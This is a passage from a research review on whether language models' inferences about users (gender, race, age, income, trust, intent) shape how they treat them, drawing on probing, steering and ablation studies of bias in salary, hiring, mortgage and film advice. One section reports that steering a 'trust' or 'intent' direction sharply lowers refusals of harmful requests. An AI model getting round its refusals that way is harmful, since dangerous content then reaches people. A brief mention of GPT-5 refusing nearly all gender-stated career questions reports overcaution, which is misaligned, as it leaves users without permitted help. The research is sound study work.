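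Shared use is the most natural reading of the results for personal dilemmas, although the study did not test it directly. The effects were much weaker on trivia questions and on questions with false premises about cancer. One possible explanation is gated use, in which the model's assumption about the user affects how comforting the answer is but not which facts it contains. Another is that the model doesn't know the correct facts, so it can't supply them whatever it assumes about the user. Cheng and colleagues favor the second explanation for the cancer questions, which require precise medical knowledge.

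### When a model registers the wish and ignores it

In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) found a clearer candidate for gated use. In the experiment, a user shares something she has made, and her opening sentence shows whether she wants recognition or criticism, for example by saying that she is proud of it or that she would rather hear about the flaws now. The rest of the message is the same in both versions: "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now."

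In all six models that Kwon tested, a probe applied just before the reply told the two wishes apart perfectly, even when the opening sentence used wording that was not in the probe's training data. A classifier that counted words did no better than chance on the new wording. So the models had combined the words of the opening sentence into a representation that was more general than the words themselves.

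When the user wanted recognition, three of the models held back unrequested feedback only 57 to 65 percent of the time. Steering them toward recognition raised this to between 85 and 98 percent. The other three models already held it back 82 to 93 percent of the time, and steering changed that rate little.

The layer where steering works also suggests a gap between having the information and using it. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe was perfect at layer 24, but steering at that layer barely changed the model's behavior (67 percent, compared with 65 percent without steering). Steering at layer 28 raised the figure to 100 percent. Kwon cautions that many features, including ones a model does use, become readable at an earlier layer than the one where steering works. This difference in layers is therefore compatible with gated use but doesn't establish it.

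It is also possible that steering only suppressed criticism. When users had asked for blunt feedback, steering Qwen2.5-3B toward recognition reduced the share of replies that gave it from 77 to 7 percent. Kwon responds that the steering direction was nearly perpendicular to a second direction fitted to whether replies contained feedback, which makes it less likely that the steering direction simply represented "less feedback". In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of replies that gave requested feedback fell only from 68 to 42 percent, so steering preserved more of the difference between the two kinds of request.

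The effect did not extend to every kind of wish. When the context implied that the user wanted either sympathy or a solution, probes identified which one with 71 to 86 percent accuracy. But in the models where Kwon ran the comparison, steering along that direction did no better than steering along random ones, so here too the information is readable but has not been shown to affect how the model treats the user.

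Kwon compares a probe's reading with an action, so the results don't show what the models would have said if asked what the user wanted. But they do limit what we can conclude from Cheng and colleagues. Steering can make a model act on an assumption it already holds but would otherwise have ignored. An assumption that changes the answer when researchers amplify it may therefore have little influence in normal use.

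### Trust, intent and refusal

Holmov and colleagues offer the most direct comparison, because they edited the same compressed user vector and scored both predictions and refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B, their edits flipped the model's answers about both groups of attributes at similar rates, averaging 79 percent for demographic attributes and 83 percent for attributes such as the user's intent and trust in AI.

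Random edits of the same size as the gender and intent edits lowered refusals of harmful requests by about 11 percentage points. The gender edit lowered them no more than that. The intent edit lowered them by 36 points, so about 25 points of that drop are specific to intent.

The intent result fits shared use, since the same edit changes both what the model says about the user and whether it refuses her. The gender result fits gated use, because the model's estimate of gender can change without affecting refusals. A well-behaved model should work this way, since a user's gender has no bearing on whether a request is dangerous. However, the comparison is weakened because the researchers chose the best steering strength for each prediction but used a single strength for the refusal figures, and they don't show that the gender edit changed the model's estimate at that strength.

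Another experiment, which built on the TalkTuner study, separated two possible causes of refusal in two small Llama models. The researcher found one direction for trusting the user and another for complying with a request. Steering along either direction greatly reduced refusals. The trust direction still had this effect after the researcher removed its overlap with the compliance direction.

With the compliance direction, the model mostly just supplied what the user had asked for, while with the trust direction it more often presented the material as serving a benign purpose or moved on to a safer, related topic. The researcher suggests that the model still represented the request as harmful but now represented the user more favorably.

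The experiment also measured the model's stated judgment of the user. In 90 short descriptions, users presented themselves as trustworthy, untrustworthy or neither, and asked whether the model considered them trustworthy. Steering toward trust made the smaller model answer yes to all three kinds of user, even those who had mentioned only that they were tall or left-handed, and made it recast users' bad traits as good ones. Steering away from trust made the model evasive, and it said there was too little evidence to judge rather than calling users untrustworthy.

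Steering with trust also had a lopsided effect on refusals. Steering away from trust had little effect on harmless requests that looked suspicious, especially in the larger model, whereas steering away from compliance made the model refuse many of them. So adding trust changed both the verdict on the user and the refusals, but subtracting it did not produce the opposite change in either. Using the same representation for both would produce this pattern.

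But the researcher acknowledges that the direction might make the model judge everything more favorably. In that case, it would improve the verdict on a user and reduce refusals without representing anything about her in particular. The researcher also discusses the verdicts only for the trust direction. If the compliance direction reduced refusals without improving the verdict, that would be half of a double dissociation. The other half would be an edit that improved the verdict without changing refusals, and neither direction did that.

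*User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models*, a 2026 workshop paper, divides a model's representation of the user into knowledge, intent, emotion and belief. It finds that each takes up a small group of related directions, and argues that a single direction is too simple a description. The position of the model's activity along these directions predicts whether it will refuse a prompt, and editing that activity changes the user profile it infers.

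Editing the profile changes the model's predictions about the user, but the paper's abstract describes the link between the profile and refusal as a correlation. The model could be using the profile to decide whether to refuse, or a hostile prompt could be affecting the profile and the refusal separately. The results are therefore consistent with shared use, but also with separate copies of the profile or with the prompt's content affecting refusal directly.

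### When the user changes in mid-conversation

If treatment depends on the model's current estimate of the user, it should change when that estimate does. The small experiment that found Llama 3.2 3B poor at stating a user's age also used 48 conversations, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which a user in one age group sends the first two messages and a user in another sends the next three. In one version, a child might say that his mother is taking over the computer. In another, questions about a teddy bear give way without warning to a request for an office memo.

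When the user announced the change, the probe switched to the new age group almost at once. Without an announcement, it took up to two exchanges on average, depending on the new user's age. It classified adolescents correctly right away in every conversation. Adolescents may be easy to identify, or the probe may tend to output "adolescent" when the evidence is unclear. In one conversation without an announcement, it still classified an adult as an adolescent after several messages.

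This part of the experiment tracked only the probe's reading. It didn't test whether the model's answers became more suitable for the new user, or whether they changed before or after the reading did. The fast updates rule out a model that never revises the first user's age, but they don't favor any of the four arrangements.

In a separate test, the researcher asked the model to state the user's age group or to give a code word assigned to that group. It did badly at both and heavily favored "child". Steering toward the user's true age group improved both kinds of answer, and steering away from it made the code words less accurate. The researcher takes this to mean that steering controls how well the model can act on what it knows about the user. A simpler explanation is that steering toward "adult" makes the model say "adult", whether or not it had worked out the user's age. Giving a code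 word is also just an indirect way of stating a prediction, so it doesn't show how the model treats the user. Steering with the same age directions did seem to change which books the model suggested, but the researcher checked this only by reading a few examples.

Conversations in which users' topics conflict with their stated identity provide better evidence, because Neplenbroek and colleagues measured both the model's estimate of the user and its answers in the same conversations. When women discussed stereotypically male topics with Llama, the probe classified them as male in 38.6 percent of cases, up from 0.4 percent with neutral topics. Indirect answers that named only men rose less, from 3.2 to 6.1 percent. When white users discussed stereotypically Hispanic topics, the probe's "Hispanic" classifications rose from 0 to 37.4 percent, and mentions of Hispanic people in the indirect answers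 rose from 0 to 11.4 percent.

The answers moved in the same direction as the estimate in both cases, though much less. The sizes aren't strictly comparable, because a model can treat a user as Hispanic without using the word. Bypass would also produce this agreement in direction, since the new topics could affect the probe and the answers independently. For gender in Gemma, the answers followed the estimate more closely, and mentions of the stereotyped group rose by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points. Gemma still generally avoided naming the stereotyped group when users asked about their gender directly.

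## Can biased treatment be removed while recognition of the person stays intact?

Suppose a chatbot recommends lower salaries to women than to men for the same job. Its developer wants to close that gap without making the chatbot call women "he" or ignore a woman's sex when she asks about heart symptoms. The developer could remove some features from the model's activity, then measure the salary gap and how well the model recognizes users' gender. If the gap closes and recognition is as accurate as before, the gap depended on some part of the model that recognition doesn't require.

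An edit might remove gender bias from a model's salary advice while leaving the model able to recognize the user's gender. This could happen even if the model uses a single estimate of gender for both, because the edit may have cut only the connection between that estimate and the advice. The result would therefore show only that recognition and advice don't depend on exactly the same parts of the model, not that the model has two estimates of gender.

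Recognition might also survive only because it is a less sensitive measure of the edit's effects. A first name such as Maria is such strong evidence of gender that the model could lose much of that evidence and still answer correctly. A double dissociation, in which a second edit damages recognition but leaves the gap in treatment, would count against this explanation.

### Names and professions in lists

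Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested the idea on race, gender and education. They want a feature to stop affecting tasks where a person's group is irrelevant but still affect tasks where the group matters. In their recognition task, Gemma-2-9B gets a list of eight first names and has to write a race (Black, White, Asian or Hispanic) or a gender (male or female) after each one. In their bias task, it has to write the same labels after professions such as nurse, engineer and janitor, which have no correct race or gender.

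The model labeled each of 400 names four times and each of 41 professions eight times. For names, the researchers measured accuracy. For professions, they measured how far the labels were from an even split, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, R) = \sum_c P(c) \log_2 \frac{P(c)}{R(c)}$$

Here $P(c)$ is the share of a profession's labels that name group $c$, and $R(c)$ is the share under an even split. If the model labels a CEO "male" all eight times, the gender score is 1. The score falls to 0.46 if it does so seven times and to 0 if it does so four times. Race has four groups, so its highest possible score is 2.

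They chose sparse autoencoder features in two main ways. The first looks for features that affect the answer. For a label $y$ and a feature $f$, the effect is

$$\text{IE} = \log p(y \mid f) - \log p(y \mid f = 0)$$

which is how much the label's log-probability drops when the researchers set the feature to zero. Measuring this for every feature would take too many runs, so they estimated it from gradients. The second way looks for features whose activity correlates with the group label across the list items, whether or not they influence it. In each case, they took the top 100 features in each layer and set them to zero at the last token of each name or profession.

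| Attribute | Features removed | Name accuracy | Bias score for professions | Change in bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | None | 94.9% | 0.910 | |
| Race | Largest effect on labels for names | 92.9% | 0.599 | −34.2% |
| Race | Correlated with race in the name task | 95.2% | 1.125 | +23.6% |
| Race | Correlated with race in the profession task | 81.1% | 1.011 | +11.1% |
| Gender | None | 87.3% | 0.686 | |
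| Gender | Largest effect on labels for names | 88.0% | 0.644 | −6.1% |
| Education | None | | 1.692 | |
| Education | Largest effect on labels for professions | | 2.969 | +75.5% |
| Education | Correlated with education level | | 1.172 | −30.7% |

For race, one edit reduced the bias score by about a third and lowered name accuracy by only 2 percentage points. Another edit lowered name accuracy by almost 14 points and slightly raised the bias score, which shows that such edits can damage name recognition. Together, these results are the study's best evidence that the two race tasks depend on partly different features, although the second edit affected both measures. Shan and Mueller compared four sets of features, none of them random, so it's unclear how much an arbitrary edit of the same size would have changed.

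They consider gender the cleaner case, because the edits reduced bias without lowering name accuracy. But the reduction amounts to only about three changed labels out of 328. The scores for CEO and supervisor each fell by 0.54 and the score for cook fell by 0.59, and these three professions account for nearly all of the average drop. A score falls by 0.54 when one of eight identical labels changes, and by 0.59 when one of seven does.

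The race result involves many more labels, but the percentages make it look clearer than it is. A bias score also falls when an edit makes the labels more random, and the model has little information for assigning a race to a profession. The edit made engineer and sheriff much less skewed, but it made some other professions, including janitor and carpenter, more skewed.

The removed features don't look like representations of race. The five that Shan and Mueller describe in detail respond to dates, numbers, scientific terms and computer code. They suggest that the model treats formal and technical language as a sign of competence, which it then associates with particular groups. The features may instead simply help the model handle a list with dashes and line breaks. The results do depend on the format. When the model had to write the label before the word, the ablations for race generally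 lowered name accuracy and increased bias, while those for gender reduced bias but also lowered name accuracy.

Ablation can make results worse, as it did for education. The reference $R$ for education is the actual schooling of people in each profession, according to US government statistics. After the researchers removed the features with the largest effect, the model defaulted to "Bachelor" for very different professions. The share of "Bachelor" answers for teachers rose from 75 to 100 percent, and counselors went from mostly "Master" to 86 percent "Bachelor". Shan and Mueller call this prior collapse because the model returns to the answer that is most common overall.

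Removing the correlated features brought the labels closer to the statistics on average. But the model went from labeling lawyers "Doctoral" every time to doing so 43 percent of the time, although American lawyers normally hold a law doctorate. The study has no recognition task for education, so it can't show whether the model still recognized how educated a person was.

The researchers also tested the gender edits on 720 sentences in which the model had to work out whom a pronoun referred to. In 240 of these, the pronoun contradicts a stereotype about a job. Accuracy on those 240 rose from 69.6 to 79.6 percent when the researchers removed the features with the largest effect on gender labels for professions. Removing any of the other three sets of features raised it to at least 78.3 percent, which is about three fewer correct answers at most. The method of choosing features hardly mattered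 here, which is another reason to compare the results with those from removing randomly chosen features.

None of these tasks measures how a model treats people, such as what advice or prices it gives them or whether it refuses their requests. When the model writes "White" after "engineer", it is making a prediction about engineers. The profession task stands in for treatment, on the assumption that a model with such associations would also treat an actual engineer differently. Both list tasks produce labels, so the race result shows a separation between two kinds of prediction, neither of them about the user.

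### Stereotypes and facts about gender

Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, are more pessimistic about separating gender bias from gender knowledge. They compared stereotyped completions, such as "she" for a nurse, with completions that follow from a word's meaning, such as "she" for a sister. For each type of prompt, they looked for the smallest subnetwork, or circuit, that reproduced at least 80 percent of the model's behavior. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for guessing gender from stereotypes fully reproduced the model's performance on prompts where a pronoun already indicated the gender.

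They then set the 50 neurons that contributed most to the stereotyped guesses to zero. The average probability of a stereotyped answer fell from 67.7 to 47.0 percent, but the probability of a factually correct gender also fell, from 91.5 to 79.9 percent, which a test of stereotypes alone would have missed. The model preferred the correct gender in every factual prompt before the edit and in about 90 percent of them afterward.

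The stereotyped answers lost more probability than the factual ones, so the overlap is incomplete. Much of the lost probability went to neutral words such as "person" rather than to the opposite gender, which is reasonable for a nurse but a mistake for a sister. When Veloso and Schütze removed only 10 neurons, the share of prompts in which Llama preferred the expected gender fell by about 1 percentage point for both stereotypes and facts.

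These results help explain the small gender effect in Gemma. An edit mild enough to preserve factual gender may also be too mild to change many stereotyped answers. But the comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different models, and one removed individual neurons while the other removed sparse autoencoder features.

### Film recommendations after ablation

The film experiments by Yan and colleagues are closer to treatment, since the models answer a simulated user whose messages hint at an identity. The researchers first had to find the layers through which the hints affect the answer. They patched the last token's activity from the hinted run into the neutral one, a layer at a time, and scored each layer $\ell$ by how closely the patched model's next-word probabilities matched those of the hinted run:

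$$\text{Score}_\ell = 1 - \frac{\text{JSD}(p_{\text{patched}},\, p_{\text{hinted}})}{\text{JSD}(p_{\text{neutral}},\, p_{\text{hinted}})}$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. A score of 1 therefore means patching the layer fully reproduces the hints' effect on the next word, and a score of 0 means patching reproduces none of that effect.

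The correlations between internal differences and changes in recommended films come from the ten highest-scoring layers. The highest correlation, 0.87, was for hints that a user of Llama-3-8B was Asian, while none exceeded 0.34 for hints that a user was White, which were ineffective. Two kinds of hint together change the films 28 to 38 percent less than the sum of their separate effects, so removing one hint's influence won't necessarily undo the same number of changes as that hint causes alone.

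The researchers ablated directions in only the top two layers for each attribute. They also removed the part of each direction that overlapped with the other attribute's direction. The table shows changes in the share of recommended films that fit a stereotype. Strength 1 removes the component exactly, and higher strengths overshoot.

| Model | Hints in the conversation | Direction ablated | Strength | Films typed by that attribute | Films typed by the other attribute | Films typed by the ablated attribute, at strength 1 |
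|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Race and gender | Gender | 5 | −0.169 | +0.004 | −0.009 |
| Mistral-7B | Gender and age | Gender | 5 | −0.039 | −0.003 | −0.005 |
| Llama-3-8B | Race and gender | Race | 2 | −0.030 | +0.002 | −0.017 |
| Qwen3-8B | Race and age | Race | 4 | −0.130 | −0.104 | −0.059 |
| Qwen3-8B | Gender and age | Gender | 5 | −0.030 | −0.128 | +0.018 |

In Qwen, unlike in Mistral, gender-typed and age-typed films became rarer together, and ablating the gender direction affected the age-typed films more. Yan and colleagues suggest that Qwen's gender and age directions lie along a shared identity axis. Of the seven cases in which the targeted films reliably became rarer, only the first three in the table left the other attribute's films unchanged.

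The last column weakens the Mistral result. When the researchers removed exactly the gender component that the conversation had produced, gender-typed films barely changed, so there is little evidence that this component normally causes many of them. The large drop required a strong push in the opposite direction, and such pushes also disturbed the answers in general. At strength 5, the lists shared 39 to 59 percent of their films with the unedited lists, compared with 76 to 89 percent at strength 1. Only Qwen's race direction reliably reduced race-typed films at strength 1, by 0.059 when the other hints were about age and by 0.019 when they were about gender.

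Telling the model to ignore demographics sometimes worked better than ablating the gender direction. In conversations that hinted at race and gender, this instruction reduced gender-typed films by 0.076 in Llama, whereas the best ablation increased them by 0.014. In Mistral, the instruction slightly increased gender-typed films in the same kind of conversation.

These comparisons involve two attributes, so they don't show whether a model can recognize one attribute without acting on it. After the gender ablation, Mistral might still recognize that the user is a woman but no longer choose films on that basis, or it might no longer recognize it. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether a probe could still read the user's identity after ablation, and that the signal they removed may have been about topic rather than identity.

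Losing recognition would not guarantee fair treatment either, as *Fair on the Surface?* found for recommendations to men and women.

### Hiring and mortgage decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether models would invite job candidates to an interview. They gave the models pairs of résumés that differed only in the candidate's name and pronouns, and told them not to discriminate. In a simple setting, the models treated the candidates almost equally. When the prompt also described the company's culture or asked for only the top 10 percent of candidates, the models favored Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

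Because a projection of zero need not mean "race unknown", the researchers set the projection onto a race direction to the midpoint between the two groups:

$$h' = h - (u^\top h - b)\,u$$

Here $u$ is the race direction, with length 1, and $b$ is the midpoint between the average projections for Black and White people. Every candidate therefore ends up with the same value, $b$, along that direction. They did this for race and gender at every token and every layer. Setting the projections to zero instead of $b$ left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

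In all four edited open models, the gap shrank to less than 2.5 percentage points, and typically to less than 1. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

Their most informative test removed names from the résumés and added membership in a college's alumni network. The models favored candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory. The same edit to race and gender directions, which the researchers had found using other texts, removed most of this gap. The edit should have made little difference if the models had simply rated Howard and Morehouse more highly as colleges. This is good evidence that the decisions depended on a representation of race, and that the college names did not affect them only by some other route.

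The edit also raised Gemma-3 12B's average acceptance rate in the realistic setting from 53.5 to 67.0 percent. Most of this 13.5-point rise must have a cause other than the correction of bias, which is Karvonen and Marks's main explanation for such changes. Closing a 12-point gap would put both groups somewhere between their old rates, at most 6 points from the old average.

They did not test whether the models could still recognize a candidate's race or gender. They say the edit is meant to neutralize the influence of these attributes on decisions without necessarily erasing the concepts. A probe that read only the edited direction would get the same value for every candidate, but other directions could still carry the information. A tool that only screens résumés may not need to recognize race or gender. The model is also answering a recruiter's questions about the candidates, so the result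 may not apply to a chatbot that advises the candidates themselves.

An unedited model can also make fair decisions while containing information about race. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that were identical except for the applicant's name. The model approved applicants with typically Black and typically White names at equal rates, but its internal activity still differed between the two groups. Comparisons between names associated with the same race suggest that the difference is not just a reaction to different words.

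This looks like gated use. Adding a multiple of the average difference between the two groups' activations made the model act on the information, and at some layers this reversed nearly all the decisions. Pushing approved White applicants toward the Black average led to denials, while the opposite push did much less. Qwen2.5 showed the reverse pattern. Even the weakest push was five times the average difference, so the experiment isn't evidence that a name alone would change a decision.

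Tripathy and Buckmann's results suggest that a model that keeps information about the person could become biased later. They produced consistent bias by training fewer than 6,000 parameters in a single layer, and another language model found prompts that made the decisions biased even though the prompts didn't ask for bias. A developer who leaves recognition intact has to accept some of this risk. Erasing the information might reduce it.

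### When removal would harm users

Yan and colleagues caution against treating all adaptation to a user's traits as bias, because some of it helps the user. For example, a child who asks a chatbot for five films benefits if it adapts to her age. An edit that made the model treat her like any other user could lead it to recommend a violent thriller.

In Qwen3-8B, ablating the race direction reduced the frequency of age-typed films almost as much as that of race-typed films. A developer who wanted only to stop racial stereotyping might therefore also weaken the model's adaptation to children. The size of this risk is uncertain because the age-typed films include those associated with adults and older people.

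An attribute can be relevant to one request and irrelevant to another. A woman's sex may matter to a question about heart symptoms but not to the salary she should request. An edit that is always active can remove the influence of sex on salary advice and keep it for medical advice only if the model uses different features for the two requests. If it uses the same features for both, the developer would have to switch the edit on for salary questions and off for medical ones.

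Recognition may also help a model avoid bias. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 models to pair the words "black" and "white" with opposites such as guilt and innocence, or weapons and harmless objects. An unbiased model would pair "black" with the negative option half the time. The 70B base model did so 64 percent of the time, and the version further trained to be helpful and safe did so 91 percent of the time. Patching experiments on the 8B models suggested that this training had made the model more likely to read the two words as colors than as races.

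The researchers then replaced the activity at these words in the trained 8B model with activity from the phrase "Race: black and white". Negative pairings fell from 97.3 to 71.2 percent. The researchers infer that a model has to represent race before its training against racial bias takes effect. If so, a developer who removed the representation of race from a chatbot might also remove what triggers it to avoid racist answers.

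It's less clear that the original pairings were racist. A model that interprets "black" as a color could pair the word with a revolver without racial bias. When Sun and colleagues instead used names associated with Black and White people, which can't be read as colors, the trained 70B model chose the negative pairing for Black names only 38.5 percent of the time.

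## How closely does treatment follow inference in frontier models and in real conversations?

Outside researchers can't read or edit the internal activity of closed models such as GPT, Gemini and Claude, so they change the prompt and compare the answers. They can also ask a model what it has inferred about a user, but they can't hold that inference fixed while the rest of the conversation changes. Most of this evidence therefore shows whether prediction and treatment change by similar amounts, not whether the same representation produces both.

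Treatment and inference often don't change by similar amounts. Frontier models have given nearly the same salary advice to users whose incomes they estimated very differently. In real conversations, advice varies a lot, but mostly for reasons other than the user's age, gender or ethnicity.

### Two users with the same salary question

In August 2026, a researcher tested GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 with two invented users. Over several messages, one mentioned boarding school and Aspen, an expensive ski resort. The other mentioned double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Both then asked the same salary question, and only after the advice did the researcher ask the model what the user earned. These were Gemini's answers:

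| | Aspen and boarding school | Double shifts and heating trouble | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated income | \$800,000 to \$1 million | about \$85,000 | 9 to 12 |
| Salary advice | \$147,500 | \$145,000 | 1.02 |

The gap in advice is roughly \$700 for each doubling of the estimated income, and may be only chance variation between two answers. Claude showed the same pattern. GPT-5.6 declined to estimate an income but cited Aspen and boarding school as cues.

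Gemini's outputs clearly dissociate, but they don't show that it had an estimate of the user's income when it gave the advice. It could have inferred one from the earlier messages only when the researcher asked. The salary question may also have affected the estimate. An income of \$85,000 is a lot for someone who works double shifts and struggles to heat an apartment, but not for someone considering a job that pays \$145,000.

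The researcher also compared the models' stereotypes about fictional characters with their treatment of users. In the models' stories, characters named José earned about \$42,000 and characters named Wei about \$111,000. But when users called José, Wei, Emily and Lakisha asked for help with a budget, the models assumed an income of \$4,000 a month for all four. That assumption is also a prediction about the user, so the comparison shows a gap between predictions about characters and predictions about users. It doesn't show that the models inferred different incomes for these users and then ignored the difference.

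Names made no visible difference to medical advice either. The researcher described chest symptoms under names including Emily, Greg, Jamal and Lakisha, and all 40 answers took the symptoms seriously and recommended an evaluation. If the models always respond to chest symptoms this way, however, the test couldn't have detected a bias that appears with milder complaints. In another test, requests signed by Emily and Michael got the same answer, although the advice did change when the user wrote that she was a woman. (GPT-5, by contrast, had refused nearly all career questions in which users stated their gender.)

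### Books and holidays

Requests that depended on taste gave different results. One user wrote in a bubbly style, with a smiling emoji and exclamation marks, to ask for a book recommendation, and another asked plainly. The bubbly user got more romance and romantic comedy, while the other got more science fiction and thrillers. When the researcher then asked the model what it had inferred, it consistently described the bubbly user as probably a woman, sometimes citing the emoji or the writing style. Travel suggestions also focused more on safety and wellness for users who seemed feminine, and more on adventure, surfing and nightlife for users who seemed masculine, even when the destinations were similar.

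The models' guesses and suggestions changed together, but the models may have suggested cheerful books simply because the messages were cheerful. Testing this requires changing the model's estimate of gender while keeping the style of the message the same. The same researcher had done this once, in the small open model Llama-3.2-3B. A user asked how to stay calm during turbulence on a nine-hour flight. Adding an emoji switched the probe's reading from male to female, and the answer focused more on anxiety and reassurance. When the researcher kept the emoji but steered the model back toward "male", the answer no longer had the extra discussion of anxiety. This supports the idea that the model uses the same representation for inference and treatment better than the book requests do, but it is a single example, and the gender direction may also affect how emotional the model's language is.

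The researcher guesses that post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, has left the models' stereotypes in place but limited when they can affect an answer. On this account, which is a form of gated use, training lets a model use an inferred identity for books, gifts, parties and holidays, where doing so looks like personalization, but not for salaries, promotions, investments or medical advice, where it would look like discrimination.

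The guess fits the results, but it is based on few prompts and no comparison with the same models before post-training. The pattern also has a simpler explanation. A salary question describes a job with a going rate, while a book request contains almost no information except how the person writes. Style would therefore matter more for books even in a model that nobody had trained to avoid discrimination.

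Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's result for GPT-5 fits the simpler reason better. GPT-5's career recommendations varied with the user's sport, the only personal fact it had, even though career advice is on the protected side of the researcher's line.

Open models also respond to hints about a user's identity when they recommend entertainment. Yan and colleagues tested nine kinds of hint about race, gender and age. Four reliably changed the films that Qwen3-8B recommended, and seven changed those that the larger Qwen3-14B recommended. Greater size did not make recommendations less sensitive to the user's apparent identity, at least between these two models.

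### A steering push is not the same dose as a cue

Before testing the frontier models, the researcher had steered three small open models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B. Steering toward high socio-economic status raised their salary recommendations by 141 percent, enough to raise a recommendation of \$80,000 to about \$193,000. The small models also recommended higher salaries to men and used less encouraging language with a woman who asked whether to apply for a job.

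The researcher steered the small models but only changed the conversation for Gemini. Comparing the small models' figure of 141 percent with Gemini's difference of 2 percent therefore doesn't show that frontier models have learned a restraint that small models lack.

The turbulence example gives an idea of how much stronger steering can be. The emoji changed the probe's reading from 88 percent male to 90 percent female. On the log-odds scale, where a probability $p$ becomes $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and even odds are 0, this is a move of about 4.2:

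$$\ln\frac{0.88}{0.12} - \ln\frac{0.10}{0.90} \approx 2.0 + 2.2 = 4.2$$

Steering back toward "male" took the reading to 99.8 percent male, a move of about 8.4, twice as large as the change it was meant to undo. The emoji's effect was itself unusually large in this case. Across the messages tested, adding an emoji moved the gender reading by only 0.62 on average, about one-fourteenth of the steering push. If the researcher steered salary advice with pushes on this scale, an increase of 141 percent is weak evidence of what a mention of boarding school would do in the same models.

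Steering also sets the model's estimate of wealth directly, whereas the model has to infer wealth from a mention of Aspen. Even two prompt cues for the same trait can have different effects. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* found that the estimated difference between racial groups changes in size, and even in direction, depending on which cue researchers use to signal race. So even though mentioning Aspen didn't change how Gemini treated users, another sign of wealth might.

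A fairer test would give both invented users' conversations to the small models without steering the models' internal activity. A study of real conversations comes close to this test, and it suggests that, without steering, small models' salary advice also differs little between groups of users.

### Advice after real conversations

In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, now working with Gabriele Sarti, added a question to the end of conversations between chatbots and real people who had reported their demographics. They used 8,011 conversations from PRISM, whose participants came from 75 countries, and 26,521 from a dataset collected in India and the United States.

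The questions come from *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) and cover salaries, government benefits, medical care, law and politics. One salary question comes from a public relations specialist with five years' experience and a job offer from a government agency in Washington. Kearney and colleagues found that non-white users got lower salary recommendations, among other differences. The new study measured the size of such differences.

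The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B 50 questions from each domain after every conversation, then averaged the answers for each domain. Where salary advice differed significantly between demographic groups, the gap between the highest and lowest groups averaged \$342 and never exceeded \$883. In the other domains, significant differences amounted to at most two of the 50 questions. But the average salary recommended for the same 50 jobs differed by as much as \$20,000 from one conversation to another.

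The \$20,000 is an extreme among thousands of conversations, so it isn't directly comparable to an average gap between groups. A fairer comparison takes pairs of PRISM users and asks how far apart their recommended salaries typically are. These are the averages for Gemma:

| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same demographic group | \$1,483 | \$1,677 |
| Different demographic groups | \$1,508 | \$1,681 |

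Changing the topic adds \$173 to \$194 to the typical difference, while changing the group adds \$4 to \$25. Most of the difference remains even when two users share both a topic and a group. PRISM sorts conversations into only 22 topics, so conversations within each topic must still vary a lot.

The other dataset has finer topics, because most of its participants started from one of 560 prepared opening messages. In that dataset, a regression on topics, demographics and many features of the language explained 78 percent of the variance in Llama's salary advice, and topics were the best predictors. Conversations about luxury travel led to higher salary recommendations, while those about job searches or tight budgets led to lower ones.

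Users who had discussed pets were more likely to be told to see a doctor. A conversation about abortion made Gemma's legal advice more favorable to the user but Qwen's less favorable. These look like cases of bypass, since it is hard to see what inference about a user would connect pets with medical care.

The models also seem to infer little about who the users are. For most attributes, Kimi K2.6's guesses were no better than always giving the most common answer, and it chose "male", "18 to 34" and "native speaker" too often. The researchers also trained probes to predict user demographics from the internal activity of Gemma and Llama at the end of each conversation. The best scores were around 40 out of 100 with all groups included, and around 70 with only two equally common groups, where chance gives about 50. The researchers conclude that inferring demographics is probably not the main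 cause of the differences in advice.

That is right for the attributes the study tested, which were mostly age, gender, ethnicity, education and similar traits. But it did not test income, the attribute most likely to connect luxury travel with a high salary. After a conversation about luxury travel, Llama may infer that the user is rich and recommend a higher salary for that reason. That inference could be wrong, because the user had only been given a prepared message about luxury travel, but a wrong inference can affect the advice as much as a correct one. The study compares advice with users' real demographics, and probes trained on real demographics can miss a belief that is usually false. So for salaries, the evidence shows that treatment varies without a matching correct inference, but it leaves open whether the models inferred wealth and used it.

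Topics can also produce differences between groups without any inference about the group. Younger PRISM users talked more about looking for jobs, and such conversations led to lower salary recommendations, which helps explain why young users got slightly lower figures. Adding topics to the regressions reduced the influence of demographic features by about 15 percent, so topics account for only part of that influence. Telling the models not to base advice on the user's characteristics made a difference only for political questions. The models had to answer questions that the users had never asked, with only a number or a yes or no, so these effects may be larger or smaller in ordinary advice.

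A voice reveals age and gender more directly than most text does, but in *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026), models that take spoken input made limited use of this information. They could adapt their answers to gender when it was directly available, but struggled to do so from the voice alone. On average, the share of suitable answers was 61 percentage points higher for children and 47 points lower for adults with spoken requests than in a text version of the test. This would happen if the models mostly chose answers suited to children, whoever was speaking.

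We still lack evidence about how inferred traits affect real users over time. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed people who used personalized models, but it excluded this question by instructing the models to use the information provided about each participant without speculating further. The paper identifies the effects of a model's own inferences as an important gap.

### Race in recommendations and in explanations

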